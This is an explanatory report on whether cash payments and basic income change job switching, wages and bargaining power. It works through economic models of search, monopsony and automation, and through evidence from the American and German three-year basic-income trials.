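Suppose a worker's utility is the natural logarithm of monthly income. The worker has a safe job at $3,000 and gets an offer of $3,300 from a new firm, with a 6% risk that the new job falls through and leaves them with $500. The average income from moving is $3,132, but the average utility is 0.94 × ln 3,300 + 0.06 × ln 500 = 7.988. Staying gives a utility of 8.006, so the worker turns the offer down.

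If the worker receives an extra $1,000 a month in every case, staying brings $4,000, with utility of 8.294. Moving brings either $4,300 or $1,500, with average utility of 8.303, so the worker accepts. The cash raises the highest risk the worker will tolerate from about 5.1% to 6.9%. This insurance force is the strongest theoretical reason to expect cash to increase job-to-job transitions.

But the same payment reduces the worker's need for a raise. Without it, a guaranteed raise from $3,000 to $3,300 adds 0.095 to utility. With it, total income rises from $4,000 to $4,300, which adds only 0.072. Finding such a job takes evenings of applications and interviews. If that effort lowers utility by 0.08, the worker will search without the payment but not with it, and so may never receive the risky offer they would have accepted.

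The theory predicts that cash will increase job switching more where losing a job leaves people with almost nothing than where public benefits are generous. If unemployment benefits would leave the same worker with $2,000 instead of $500, the payment raises the highest tolerable risk only from 19.0% to 20.1%. Cash then adds little insurance but reduces the value of a raise as much as it does in the $500 case.

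How long the payments last also matters. A worker who receives $1,000 a month for three years and spreads the $36,000 over 30 years spends only $100 more a month. A guaranteed raise from $3,000 to $3,300 is still worth 0.092. But the worker can draw on the savings if a new job fails. For people who can save, temporary cash should therefore reduce the desire for higher pay less than permanent cash does, while still providing some insurance.

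### Trading pay for better conditions

Cash can also change which jobs people move to. Bernhard and colleagues present a version of their model in which workers search while employed and each job offer comes with fixed amenities. A worker moves if the new job's pay and amenities together give more utility than the old job's.

Suppose a worker earning $3,000 a month can take a job at $2,700 with a much shorter commute, worth 0.09 in utility. The pay cut lowers utility by 0.105, so the worker refuses. With $1,000 a month in cash, the cut lowers utility by only 0.078, so the worker accepts. But a worker who already has the short commute might give it up for $300 more without the cash, and would keep it with the cash. Cash encourages moves to more pleasant jobs and discourages moves to better-paid, less pleasant ones.

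The total number of moves could therefore rise or fall even if every recipient ended up in a more suitable job. Any rise could also be temporary, because workers in well-suited jobs have less reason to leave. Bernhard and colleagues expected recipients to move to jobs with better amenities and lower pay, but their trial found no increase in such moves.

### How easy switching raises pay

In the bargaining model, each worker negotiates alone. Many employers instead set one wage for a job and lose the workers who can do better elsewhere. Such an employer can hold pay down further when workers are less ready to leave. Economists call this ability monopsony power, and an employer can have it without being the only one in town. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) measures it by the firm's labour supply elasticity, ε, which is the percentage change in a firm's workforce when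 that firm alone changes its wage by 1%. If ε is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workers.

Take a firm with 100 workers on $20 an hour and an elasticity of 2. To attract one more worker, it must raise the wage by 0.5%, or 10 cents. The newcomer costs $20.10, and paying the other 100 workers 10 cents more costs another $10. The firm will therefore hire only someone who produces about $30 an hour. In general, a firm that sets pay to maximise profit chooses:

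wage = ε/(1 + ε) × the value of what an extra worker produces

With an elasticity (ε) of 2, workers receive two-thirds of what an extra worker produces. Caldwell and colleagues collected estimates from 73 studies and found a median elasticity of 1.9, which would also put pay at about two-thirds, and a mean of 3.0, which would put it at about three-quarters.

Many studies have data only on how pay affects departures, so they double that response to estimate ε. A pay cut makes more workers leave and fewer join, and because workers who leave one firm often join another, the two responses are about equal on average. Naidu and Carr (2022), in *If You Don't Like Your Job, Can You Always Quit?*, put the response of quits at 2 to 3 in the studies with the most credible variation in wages. Doubling this gives an ε of 4 to 6, which implies pay of roughly 80% to 86% of what a worker produces.

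Suppose that simpler applications or portable health insurance raise ε from 2 to 4. If an extra worker still produces $30 an hour, the firm's most profitable wage rises from $20 to $24. Everyone on that wage gets the increase, including people who have never looked for another job. Studies that count only job moves would miss this benefit. The number of moves might fall, because a worker earning $24 has less reason to leave.

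Reducing friction can remove only part of employers' power over pay. The Economic Policy Institute's edition of Naidu and Carr's paper describes an experiment that randomly varied the pay of Uber drivers, some of whom also drove for its rival Lyft. Switching between the two took little more than opening another app, yet the elasticity was only 4 to 5. Caldwell and colleagues think differences in what workers want from a job are probably the main source of employers' power. A parent who works next to their child's nursery may accept lower pay even if applying elsewhere is easy.

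The pay formula also assumes that wages are the employer's only tool and that the supply of workers is its only constraint. A minimum wage or workers' sense of fairness can force a firm to pay more than the formula implies. The general link between easy switching and higher pay is more reliable than a forecast of exactly $24.

Cash alone could strengthen or weaken employers' power. It helps workers afford to search or quit, which should raise ε. But Kasy and Lehner, in their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, acknowledge that it might also make workers respond less to differences in pay. Suppose a worker earns $3,000, produces output worth $4,500, and ε is 2. After everyone receives $1,000, a 10% pay cut lowers the worker's total income by 7.5%, so fewer people leave over it. If workers respond only to percentage changes in total income, the most profitable wage falls to about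 $2,667. The worker is still $667 better off, but the employer captures the other $333.

Kasy and Lehner consider lower wages unlikely, because cash also improves workers' outside option. It is unclear how much this affects wages in practice. Green (2023), in *Basic Income and the Labour Market*, cites evidence that better job options in other industries raise pay considerably, while changes in unemployment benefits had no effect on wages in Austria. He suggests that workers may not be able to threaten credibly to quit when the alternative is an income near the poverty line. If so, making other jobs easier to reach may improve workers' bargaining position more than cash does.

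### When everyone gets the money

Bernhard and colleagues hold the rate of job offers fixed, which is reasonable for 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million. A national payment could change that rate. If workers hold out for better terms, each filled job earns the employer less and firms advertise fewer jobs. If workers accept lower pay because they keep the payment when they start work, firms may advertise more.

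In Green's model, the effect depends on the benefit that basic income replaces. For example, welfare might pay $10,000 a year and stop entirely when someone takes a job, while a basic income might pay $20,000 and shrink by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone taking a $12,000 job would give up $10,000 under welfare but only $6,000 under the basic income, so an employer could offer less and still attract them. Someone taking a $30,000 job would give up $10,000 under welfare but $15,000 under the basic income, so they could hold out for more. Green concludes that replacing Canadian welfare with a basic income could lower the lowest wages while raising those somewhat higher up.

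Green also questions whether cash would make employers improve bad jobs. Suppose better ventilation costs a firm $2 an hour per worker and workers would give up $3 an hour to have it. The firm gains by installing it and paying a little less, with or without a basic income. If the ventilation costs $4, the firm won't install it either way. In his model, a payment that raises wages closes some of the least productive jobs, but some of these are pleasant and others unpleasant, so the share of bad jobs could rise or fall.

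This result depends on assuming that bad conditions have a fixed dollar cost. If an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, cash raises the amount they would pay to avoid those conditions. A worker with log utility and $3,000 a month would give up about $231 to avoid an unpleasantness worth 0.08 in utility, and the same worker with $4,000 would give up about $308. A firm that could fix the problem for $270 a month per worker would do so only in the second case, so this income effect restores part of the argument that cash improves jobs.

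Green also objects that one person's departure rarely changes a workplace. Ventilation and respectful management benefit all the staff, so workers may need to press for them together, and a personal income doesn't organise workers to do that. He notes that where firms must pay for improvements before they hire, a higher income out of work can let people search longer and so increase the share of good jobs, but that regulation would do this more directly.

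Rauh and Dos Santos (2022), in *How do transfers and universal basic income impact the labor market*, use a model fitted to American data to simulate replacing all existing transfers and unemployment insurance with a payment of nearly $12,500 a year to each household. When firms can adjust their vacancies, the rate at which unemployed people find jobs rises by 17 percentage points and output grows by 0.5%. When the number of vacancies per searcher is held fixed, the job-finding rate falls by 4.5 points and output falls by 7%.

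Hiring increases largely because workers lose unemployment insurance, which weakens their bargaining position and makes each new job more profitable for employers. Average wages fall by 2.8%, partly because of the taxes that fund the payment. If the government keeps unemployment insurance alongside the basic income, unemployment instead rises by 0.8 percentage points and output falls by 6%. The extra hiring therefore does little to support the idea that cash gives workers more power to refuse bad jobs.

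These simulations measure how quickly unemployed people find work, and in Green's model people meet employers only while unemployed. Neither result directly predicts how often workers move from one job to another. But workers can switch only if another employer has an opening, so a universal payment that reduced vacancies could make switching less common even if it made every worker more willing to risk it.

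## What economic models say about paying people as machines replace labour

In search models, cash changes which jobs workers accept but not what they can produce. Other economists have built models in which machines change the value of work, to find out when paying people regardless of work becomes efficient. They use "efficient" in two senses. In the looser sense, a policy is efficient if it raises the sum of everyone's welfare, so moving a dollar from someone who barely notices the loss to someone who needs it more can count as a gain. In the stricter sense, the winners must gain enough that they could compensate the losers.

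### When work is no longer worth the time

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Juelfs mostly use the looser sense. They imagine a planner who cares equally about everyone, knows what each person can produce and can move income around freely. The planner gives everyone the same income and asks people to work only if their output is worth more than the free time they give up.

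Suppose an extra dollar adds 1/*c* to the welfare of someone with an income of *c*, and an hour of free time adds 0.0003. When everyone has $20,000 a year, an hour of work that produces $10 adds 0.0005, so it is worth doing. If machines raise everyone's income to $40,000, that hour still produces $10 but adds only 0.00025, so the worker should stop. Someone who produces $30 an hour still adds 0.00075 and should keep working. The planner therefore has the least productive people stop working first, whereas benefits with a work condition push those same people into jobs.

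This result depends on the planner being able to redistribute income without weakening anyone's reason to work. No government can do that, because a person who gets the same income either way has no financial reason to keep producing $30 an hour. Korinek and Juelfs accept this, and while wages still matter they favour aid for people with low incomes, with no work requirement, which they judge more efficient than a UBI. They favour a UBI once labour has lost most of its value, because nearly everyone would then need support and the remaining income would come from capital and be harder to measure than wages.

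The result also changes if work is more than a sacrifice of free time. People who enjoy their jobs enough should keep working even if their work produces nothing of value. The government should subsidise work if it also benefits others, for instance by keeping politics stable, or if people underestimate how much they need a routine. Korinek and Juelfs expect society to find other sources of these benefits eventually. They point out that retirement makes people happier on average, while unemployment makes them miserable. But retirees are older and have usually planned to stop, so their experience is weak evidence of how a 30-year-old would cope without work.

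Their insurance argument comes closer to the stricter sense of efficiency. Many people would want to insure themselves against their skills becoming worthless, but hardly anyone sells such a policy, and the median American family's wealth equals only about two years of income. Public income support can partly replace the missing insurance. The argument doesn't depend on Martin Ford's worry about weak demand, which Korinek and Juelfs reject.

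### Wages when machines can do everything

Labour's share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes mainly to the owners of land and of capital, such as machinery, buildings and software. Korinek and Juelfs cite research showing that labour's share has fallen in most countries in recent decades.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that labour's share of income could fall to almost nothing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. In his model, machines then take on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People may work alongside them or keep jobs that growth does not need, such as live performance.

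No worker can then earn more than the cost of the computing power that would do the same work. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each able to do the work of one unit of computing power, and a unit produces $50,000 a year. With 100 units, the economy produces $10 million a year and workers receive half. With 9,900 units, it produces $500 million and workers receive 1%, but each still earns $50,000.

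Restrepo shows that total wages would be no lower than before AI. If wages fell below that level, a representative group of workers could form a zone without AI, reproduce the old economy and earn the old wages. Since workers as a group do not become poorer in this model, the case for a universal income is that most people would otherwise miss out on enormous new wealth.

But the proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and electricity, it has to outbid data centres for them, and total wages can fall. Korinek and Juelfs expect wages to drop below the cost of staying alive if machines keep getting better than people at turning energy and raw materials into goods. In their example, replacing a worker in the hardest job costs $1 billion at first, and the cost halves every two years, reaching $1,000 after about 40 years. Restrepo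 thinks AI would limit any fall in wages by expanding the supply of energy and land. He shows that wages and land rents together would still rise, though workers who rent could be worse off.

In Restrepo's model, some workers can lose heavily even if total wages hold up. When computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. When it is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, and pay for a skill can drop suddenly. The model therefore supports temporary help for those workers as well as a permanent way of sharing the returns to computing power.

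It also removes one benefit that Korinek and Juelfs attribute to cash. In their model, people who receive cash work less, which makes labour scarcer and raises wages. If computing costs set the wage, having fewer workers will not raise it.

### When automation goes too fast

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) makes a case for intervention that meets the stricter standard and doesn't depend on machines replacing everyone. It assumes that displaced workers are slow to move into other jobs and can't borrow much in the meantime.

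Suppose automating a task costs a displaced worker $100 of income this year but adds $108 next year by making the economy more productive. A worker who can borrow $100 at 5% repays $105 and comes out ahead. A worker who cannot borrow may value $100 now as much as $120 next year, and so loses. Firms compare costs and benefits using the market interest rate, so they ignore this loss. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that firms automate too fast, even from the viewpoint of a government with no wish to reduce inequality. In their quantitative model, slowing automation to the best speed raises welfare by 4%.

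This result depends on the limit on borrowing. If workers could borrow freely against future earnings, or the government could replace their income exactly when they needed it, this reason for slowing automation would disappear. Cash therefore addresses the cause of the problem, but temporary payments or loans to displaced workers would do so at far lower cost than a UBI. Ordinary benefits may not be enough, since slowing automation still brings important gains in the model when social insurance is generous. The case for taxing automation fades as new generations train for other occupations.

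### A UBI in an economy like today's

Models of a UBI in the present economy often give much worse results, because people still produce most output, and the taxes that fund the payment discourage them from working.

*Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) models families over several generations. Parents decide how much to work and save, how much to spend on their children's skills, and how much money to give them as they start adult life. The children then decide whether to go to college. Every adult receives $8,000 a year in 2000 dollars, equivalent to Yang's $1,000 a month in 2020. A higher tax on wages funds the payments.

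In the 2022 revision of the paper, Daruich and Fernández calculated that the average tax on an extra dollar of wages would rise by 28.6 percentage points at once and by another 6.1 points over time. The long-run effects are large:

| Outcome | Long-run change |
|---|---|
| Total output | −19.9% |
| Capital | −26.9% |
| Hours worked by people without a degree | −23.4% |
| Hours worked by graduates | −16.7% |
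| Parents' spending on children's skills | −11.5% |
| Share of young people going to college | −4.3% |
| Inequality of after-tax income | −50.5% |

Adults alive when the policy starts lose as much welfare as they would from a 6% cut in consumption. Later generations lose the equivalent of 22%. The UBI costs 18% of output at first and about 22% after output shrinks. (The paper gives 28%, which does not follow from its other figures.)

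Most of the long-run loss comes from lower saving and lower investment in children. When Daruich and Fernández hold the capital stock and interest rate fixed, as if foreign savers made up the shortfall, current adults gain 2.4% and later generations lose only 4.2%. When children's skills also stop depending on what parents spend, later generations lose 0.8%. The losses also depend on how strongly workers respond to taxes. In a version where they respond less, current adults lose 2.1% and the long-run loss is 11.7%.

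The choice of tax can reverse the result. When a consumption tax funds the UBI, every generation gains on average, though Daruich and Fernández show that the gain comes from relying less on wage taxes. Two rival models they discuss, by Conesa and colleagues and by Luduvice, also produce long-run gains. Both use consumption taxes and leave out parents' investment in their children.

In *Universal Basic Income*, Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2022) rank three ways a UBI causes harm. Higher taxes do the most harm, by driving people out of the workforce. The second is lower saving. People with a guaranteed income put less aside for emergencies, which leaves the economy with less capital. The income effect, which is most of what pilots measure, comes third. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that adding a UBI to existing programmes lowers output and average welfare, while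 replacing some of those programmes with a UBI raises average welfare but leaves some people worse off.

Automation would change these results by reducing labour's share of output. When that share is 60%, a 20% fall in work reduces output by roughly 12%. When it is 5%, the same fall reduces output by about 1%. But a 20% fall in capital would then reduce output by about 19%, compared with 8% when capital's share is 40%. As machines replace labour, governments can worry less about discouraging work but must worry more about discouraging investment.

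Daruich and Fernández tested a version of their model with more frequent job loss and found smaller losses for current adults but larger ones for later generations. They did not add extra output from the machines that displace people, so the test includes the damage from automation but not the wealth that is supposed to pay for a UBI.

### What tax rate a UBI would need

If a tax on capital income pays for the whole programme, the required rate is the programme's cost as a share of output divided by capital's share of output.

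| Economy | UBI as a share of output | Capital's share | Tax rate on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital receives 40% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Capital receives 60% | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| Capital receives 60%, output has doubled | 5% | 60% | 8% |

The rate is 8% only if the payment stays the same in dollars while output doubles. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a theoretical study, suggests tying the payment to output instead. The cost would then stay at 10% of output and the rate at 17%.

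These rates come on top of existing taxes, and automation would also reduce what governments collect from wages. For example, a 30% tax on wages would raise 18% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 12% when the share falls to 40%. Filling that gap would take another 10 percentage points of tax on capital income, bringing the total extra rate to 27%, compared with 25% before capital's share rose. A larger capital share therefore doesn't make a UBI cheaper unless output also grows faster than the government's other spending.

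The gross cost of a UBI is the total of all the payments. Korinek and Juelfs noted in 2022 that $1,000 a month for every American would use up almost all federal revenue. The net cost is smaller because many people fund their own payments through tax. Suppose five people earn nothing, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and a 25% tax on earnings funds a $10,000 payment to each. The gross cost is $50,000. But the person on $40,000 pays and receives the same amount, and the two highest earners transfer only $15,000 to the two lowest, which is the net cost. The net cost better measures how much money changes hands, as supporters say, but the effect on work depends on the tax rate, which is still 25%.

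Capital can also move abroad, and companies can hide profits or book them in low-tax countries. Suppose each percentage point of tax removes 1% of the capital income that the government could otherwise tax. If capital receives 40% of output, a 25% tax rate then raises only 7.5% of output. The most the tax can raise is 10% of output, at a rate of 50%. Agreements between countries to tax profits at similar rates could therefore affect the cost as much as the size of the payment does.

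### How productive AI would have to be

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates how productive AI must become for its income to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult, a total equal to 11% of output. He assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that running AI uses up 60% of the income it generates, and that the government collects 14.5% of the remainder, about the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits. AI would then have to be about 5.6 times as productive on those tasks as today's automation. If the government collected a third of that remainder, 3.2 times would be enough.

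The figure of 5.6 cannot describe a real economy. Under these assumptions, the government receives 14.5% of 40%, or 5.8%, of AI income, so it could raise 11% of output only if AI income equalled 190% of output. If it collected a third of that 40% instead, AI income would have to be 83% of output, which is possible but extreme. At today's tax rates, no increase in productivity could fund the payment in this model. This strengthens Nayebi's conclusion that capability alone is not enough.

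The 3.2 figure is also sensitive to how Nayebi models better AI. In Nayebi's equations, better AI gives automated tasks more weight in the economy, which increases the share of income going to AI's owners. Economists more often treat better machines as equivalent to more machines. When human tasks are hard to replace, as Nayebi assumes, this approach makes automated work cheap and human work relatively scarce, so the owners' share falls. Nayebi rejects this version because it would make capability look less important. But in Nayebi's version, more capable AI lowers total output if the amounts of labour and machinery stay the same, which makes the exact thresholds hard to trust.

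The budget sum doesn't depend on those equations. Lower running costs or a smaller payment would reduce the share of output that AI income has to reach. If running costs fell from 60% of AI income to 20% and the government collected a third of the rest, AI income would have to be 42% of output. If costs stayed at 60% but the payment were only 5% of output, AI income would have to be 38%. Letting a few firms dominate the market would also create larger profits to tax, but those profits would come from charging customers higher prices, as Nayebi acknowledges.

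### Taxing AI or owning it

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats capital, labour and AI as separate things to tax. A tax on AI alone could target unusually large profits without raising the cost of ordinary buildings and machinery. But tax officials would have to decide how much of a company's profit came from AI, and companies would have a strong incentive to attribute that profit to other sources.

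The study also notes that an equal payment alone leaves the variance of incomes unchanged. If one person has $20,000 and another has $80,000, giving each $10,000 leaves them $60,000 apart, although the richer person now has three times as much as the poorer one instead of four times. The gap in dollars narrows only if the tax takes more from the richer person.

A public fund that owns shares in AI companies could pay a dividend without taxing their profits each year. If capital receives 40% of output and the fund earns the average return, it would need to own a quarter of all capital to pay out 10% of output, and somewhat more to cover the replacement of worn-out equipment. Companies can reduce their taxes by booking profits abroad, but the fund would still earn its share of those profits. The government would first have to buy the shares or require companies to hand them over.

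Norway has built such a fund from oil revenue. Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its invested reserves. A fund that paid out only half its return would need to own at least half of all capital to pay the same dividend.

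## Trials that tracked job changes: Texas, Illinois and Germany

In theory, extra cash can make people more or less likely to change jobs. Two recent trials, one in Texas and Illinois and the other in Germany, tested this by paying randomly chosen people a large sum every month for three years and following their work in detail.

### The American trial

The American trial grew out of the basic-income study that Sam Altman announced in 2016. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes how two non-profits gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month with no conditions and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had a household income of at most three times the federal poverty line in 2019. The average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

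The researchers did not have to rely on what people told them. They combined surveys, which 96% of participants answered at the end, with the earnings that employers report to state unemployment insurance agencies and with time diaries that participants kept on a phone app. The September 2025 revision of the paper gives these results:

| Outcome | Effect of the cash |
|---|---|
| Share of people taking part in the labour market | 3.9 percentage points lower |
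| Recipients' working hours | 1 to 2 fewer a week |
| Recipients' own income, not counting the payments | about $1,800 a year lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 |
| Hourly wage | no gain above 60 cents |
| Index of job quality | no gain above 0.022 standard deviations |

The control group also received a little money, so recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. Not counting the transfers, recipients' own income fell by 16 cents for each extra dollar. Partners and other adults in the household also worked less, so household income fell by 29 cents per dollar. The average household was therefore roughly $8,100 better off each year.

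Incomes rose in both groups over the three-year trial, but they rose more slowly among recipients, and the gap grew. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work by more than these averages suggest.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The time-use data rule out all but very small increases in childcare, job search or self-improvement. Recipients were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they were no more likely to have started one. Younger recipients may have studied more, though recipients overall did not earn significantly more degrees.

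### Longer spells out of work, but no better jobs

Recipients' spells out of work were about 10% longer, which could be worthwhile if they used the time to find better jobs.

The search model gives a rough estimate of how much better those jobs should have been. The worker in the earlier example gets one offer a month and accepts any job with a match quality above 40. Raising that threshold to about 45 would make the search last 10% longer and improve the average match by 4%. For someone earning $15 an hour, a 4% raise is about 60 cents, which is also the largest average wage gain consistent with the trial's results. The average gain across all recipients would be smaller, since only those who took a new job could get the raise. The wage result therefore can't rule out a benefit of the size the model predicts.

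The result for job quality is harder to explain away. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no substantive improvement in any of them. If job quality follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.022 standard deviations would move an average job from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Earlier European studies disagree about whether generous unemployment benefits lead to better jobs, but they usually had to infer quality from pay or how long a job lasted.

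Recipients may not have spent any of the extra weeks looking for work. The trial found no increase in time spent searching, and a spell without a job also includes resting, studying or being ill. Recipients were more likely to report a disability that limited the work they could do, perhaps because they had seen a doctor more often.

Recipients were more likely than the control group to have applied for work recently, but they applied for fewer positions on average. They may have been more selective, since a person with $1,000 coming in can skip a warehouse vacancy and wait for something better. But the cash could also have made finding a job less urgent, or drawn in people who search only casually. Suppose 50 of every 100 people apply for jobs and send 10 applications each. If cash prompts another six people to apply and they send two each, the average per applicant falls from 10 to about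 9, even though nobody has become more selective.

Recipients did not end up in better jobs, even though selective applicants should. The cash may have made some of them choosier without improving their options, since it did not significantly reduce participants' barriers to employment. A person who can't find childcare for a night shift, or whose criminal record deters employers, may face the same few vacancies with or without the money.

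The clearest sign of greater mobility is that recipients were more likely to move to a different local labour market, such as another city and its suburbs. Cash should help with the cost of such a move. But the job markets they moved to were not significantly better. Many people move to be near family or to find cheaper housing, and these moves may be worth a lot to them even if they don't help their careers.

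These findings cover what should come before a move to a new employer, such as applications and a willingness to take risks, and what should follow it, such as better pay and conditions. None of them counts the moves themselves. The results are mixed for measures like applications and risk-taking, and close to zero for measures like pay and conditions.

### Why Texas and Illinois might differ

The averages combine two states with different policies for low-paid workers. Illinois offers Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to nearly all poor adults. Texas generally refuses it to adults without children or a disability, however poor they are. Illinois had also raised its minimum wage to $13 an hour by 2023, while Texas kept the federal minimum of $7.25.

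Both differences suggest that cash would increase job switching more in Texas. Workers who lose a job there have less to fall back on, so the cash should matter more. Pay can also vary more among low-paid jobs where the legal minimum is low, so a worker may gain more by moving. But $1,000 a month does not replace health insurance for a Texas worker with an expensive illness, who may stay in the same job even with the cash.

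Such a difference would be hard to detect in a trial of this size. If half the participants lived in each state, the margin of error on the difference between the states would be twice the margin on the overall effect. Vivalt and colleagues found weak or even positive effects on work in some groups, but most of those estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from the overall result.

### The German trial

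More than two million people applied to join the German trial after the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") and the research institute DIW Berlin advertised it in August 2020. Participants had to be aged 21 to 40, live alone and have a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. People on long-term unemployment benefits could not take part, because the state would have cut their benefits by up to the full amount of the payment.

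From June 2021, the charity paid 107 people €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years. This raised their incomes by 46% to 110%. The 1,580 people in the control group received only small fees for answering surveys. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports 122 recipients because the charity also paid 15 volunteers who had agreed to talk to journalists. The researchers left them out of the analysis.

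With so few recipients, chance could have produced two groups that differed from the start. Bernhard and colleagues reduced this risk by sorting applicants into sets of 32 people who were alike in 28 respects, including income, savings, health and political views. They selected 53 of these sets and drew two recipients at random from each, plus one extra person. They measured how each person's work had changed since before the trial.

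For 99 recipients and 1,278 controls, they also obtained the records that employers send to the social security system. Recipients who wanted to make basic income look good could not influence these records, though they leave out civil servants and the self-employed. The June 2025 version of the paper reports these effects:

| Outcome | Recipients compared with controls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
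| Employed | −0.3 points | −5.2 to +4.6 |
| Employed full time | −5.1 points | −10.4 to +0.2 |
| Employed part time | +3.0 points | −3.1 to +9.1 |
| Working for a new employer | −4.0 points | −10.5 to +2.5 |
| Monthly earnings after tax | −€54 | −€153 to +€45 |
| Weekly hours (from surveys) | −1.3 | −3.3 to +0.6 |

The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. A standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. For new employers, the estimate is −4.0 points and the standard error is 3.3 points, so the interval runs from about −10.5 to 2.5 points. Every interval in the table includes zero.

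Recipients spent 20.8% of the period working for a new employer, compared with 24.8% for controls. The interval for the difference excludes a rise of more than 2.5 percentage points, about a tenth of the control group's figure, but it doesn't exclude a fall of two-fifths. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large increase in lasting moves to new employers, but it cannot show whether cash makes such moves slightly more common, much rarer or neither.

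Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of recipients, so even an unlimited control group would have narrowed the interval by only about 4%. Halving the interval would have taken about 400 recipients, and three years of payments to 107 people already cost €4.6 million.

### Less searching in Germany

The surveys show that recipients looked for other jobs less than controls did. They sent an average of 0.98 applications every six months, compared with 1.51 in the control group, and searched for 0.54 hours a week instead of 0.90. These gaps widened over time.

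The evidence for them is fairly strong but not conclusive. In one standard test, the probability of gaps this large arising by chance is about 1%. In a second test, which repeatedly reshuffles who counts as a recipient and recalculates the gap, it is just above the usual 5% limit. The researchers also did not ask these questions before the payments began, so they could not subtract any earlier difference.

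This fits the prediction that cash does less to encourage switching where public benefits are generous. The German recipients already had unemployment insurance, and their health insurance did not depend on a particular employer.

However, recipients did not become noticeably more demanding. On average, they said they would need €2,424 a month after tax to accept a new job, while controls said €2,497. The interval around this difference excludes an increase of more than about €92. Recipients and controls also wanted almost the same level of job amenities, and both said they would quit over a pay cut of about 11%. These answers do not show that the cash gave recipients more power to refuse a job.

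If anything changed, it was how much they worked. The shift from full-time to part-time work came mostly in the middle of the trial. It cost the state an estimated €94 a month per recipient in lost taxes and social security contributions, or 8% of the payment, though this estimate too is statistically compatible with no loss.

### The disputed claim about job changes

Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's own website contradicts this account. *People work better when they're not driven by fear* reports that a "significantly higher percentage" of recipients than controls changed jobs, mostly in the first 18 months, but gives no figure and does not identify the data behind the claim.

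The researchers' own publications do not obviously support it. DIW Berlin announced the results in a weekly report article, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract covers employment, hours, saving and mental health but not job changes. The companion paper on wellbeing, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025), leaves the labour-market results to Bernhard and colleagues, whose estimate suggests the opposite.

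Both results could be correct if they measure different things. The website refers to the percentage of people who changed jobs, which suggests a count of everyone who moved at least once. Bernhard and colleagues measured the share of time people spent with a new employer. Someone who moves in the last month of the trial counts fully in the first measure and hardly at all in the second, so late moves could raise the first without raising the second much. But the website says the job changes came early in the trial, when they would affect the second measure most.

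A rough calculation shows how far apart the results are. If 40% to 50% of controls changed jobs at least once, the share among the 107 recipients would have to be about 10 points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. Suppose an extra 10 in every 100 recipients changed employer at an even rate over the first 18 months and then stayed. They would spend an average of 27 of the 36 months with the new employer, which would add 7.5 points to the share of time in the records, but the interval allows an increase of only 2.5 points.

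The timing also conflicts with the claim about the first 18 months. Bernhard and colleagues describe recipients as slightly slower to move to new employers, with some catching up towards the end. Their appendix gives the period as "36 (currently 30) months", so the averages may leave out the last six months, when recipients could have caught up further, but moves that late would not support the claim.

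The website's claim can therefore be right only if most of the extra job changes were brief or did not appear in the records. Some may have been moves into self-employment, but in the surveys self-employment rose by only 0.3 points more among recipients than among controls. In the records, recipients spent 37.3% of the period away from the workplace where they had started, whether in another job, self-employed, studying or unemployed, compared with 38.4% for controls. These figures are uncertain enough that recipients could have made some extra moves into unrecorded work, but they give no sign of such moves.

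Changes within the same workplace are a more promising explanation. The records identify each workplace, so they miss a nurse's move from the night ward to the day clinic of the same hospital, which she might still report in a survey as a job change. Bernhard and colleagues suggest internal moves as one possible reason recipients seemed slightly happier with their working conditions, though that difference was not significant either.

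The website also reports that recipients worked an hour a week less than controls and were more satisfied with their work after 18 months. Both findings are close to the published survey results, so they probably come from the surveys. If the claim about job changes does too, internal moves could account for much of the conflict.

Chance could also play a part. Researchers who compare two groups on 20 unrelated outcomes should expect one "significant" difference even if the cash did nothing. The website reports a significant increase in the share of recipients enrolled in academic studies. But Bernhard and colleagues found that enrolment in any training or education rose by 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.7. A narrower category can produce a significant result where a broader one does not, so readers need to know how many categories the researchers tried.

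Mein Grundeinkommen campaigns for basic income, and the web page ends with a request for donations. That doesn't make the claim false, but the page is loosely worded elsewhere too. The project writes there that "no one stops working", although recipients' employment fell by 4.5 points from before the trial, about as much as the 4.2-point fall among controls. Unless the project publishes the figures behind its claim, the employer records are the better evidence, and they do not show that cash increased moves between employers.

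Many recipients seem to feel that the money changed their working lives. When the researchers asked them at the end of the trial to describe in their own words how the money had affected them, 37% mentioned changes in work or education. But many people in their twenties and thirties change jobs or courses within three years anyway, and the researchers could not ask the control group the same question for comparison.

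### More satisfied without moving

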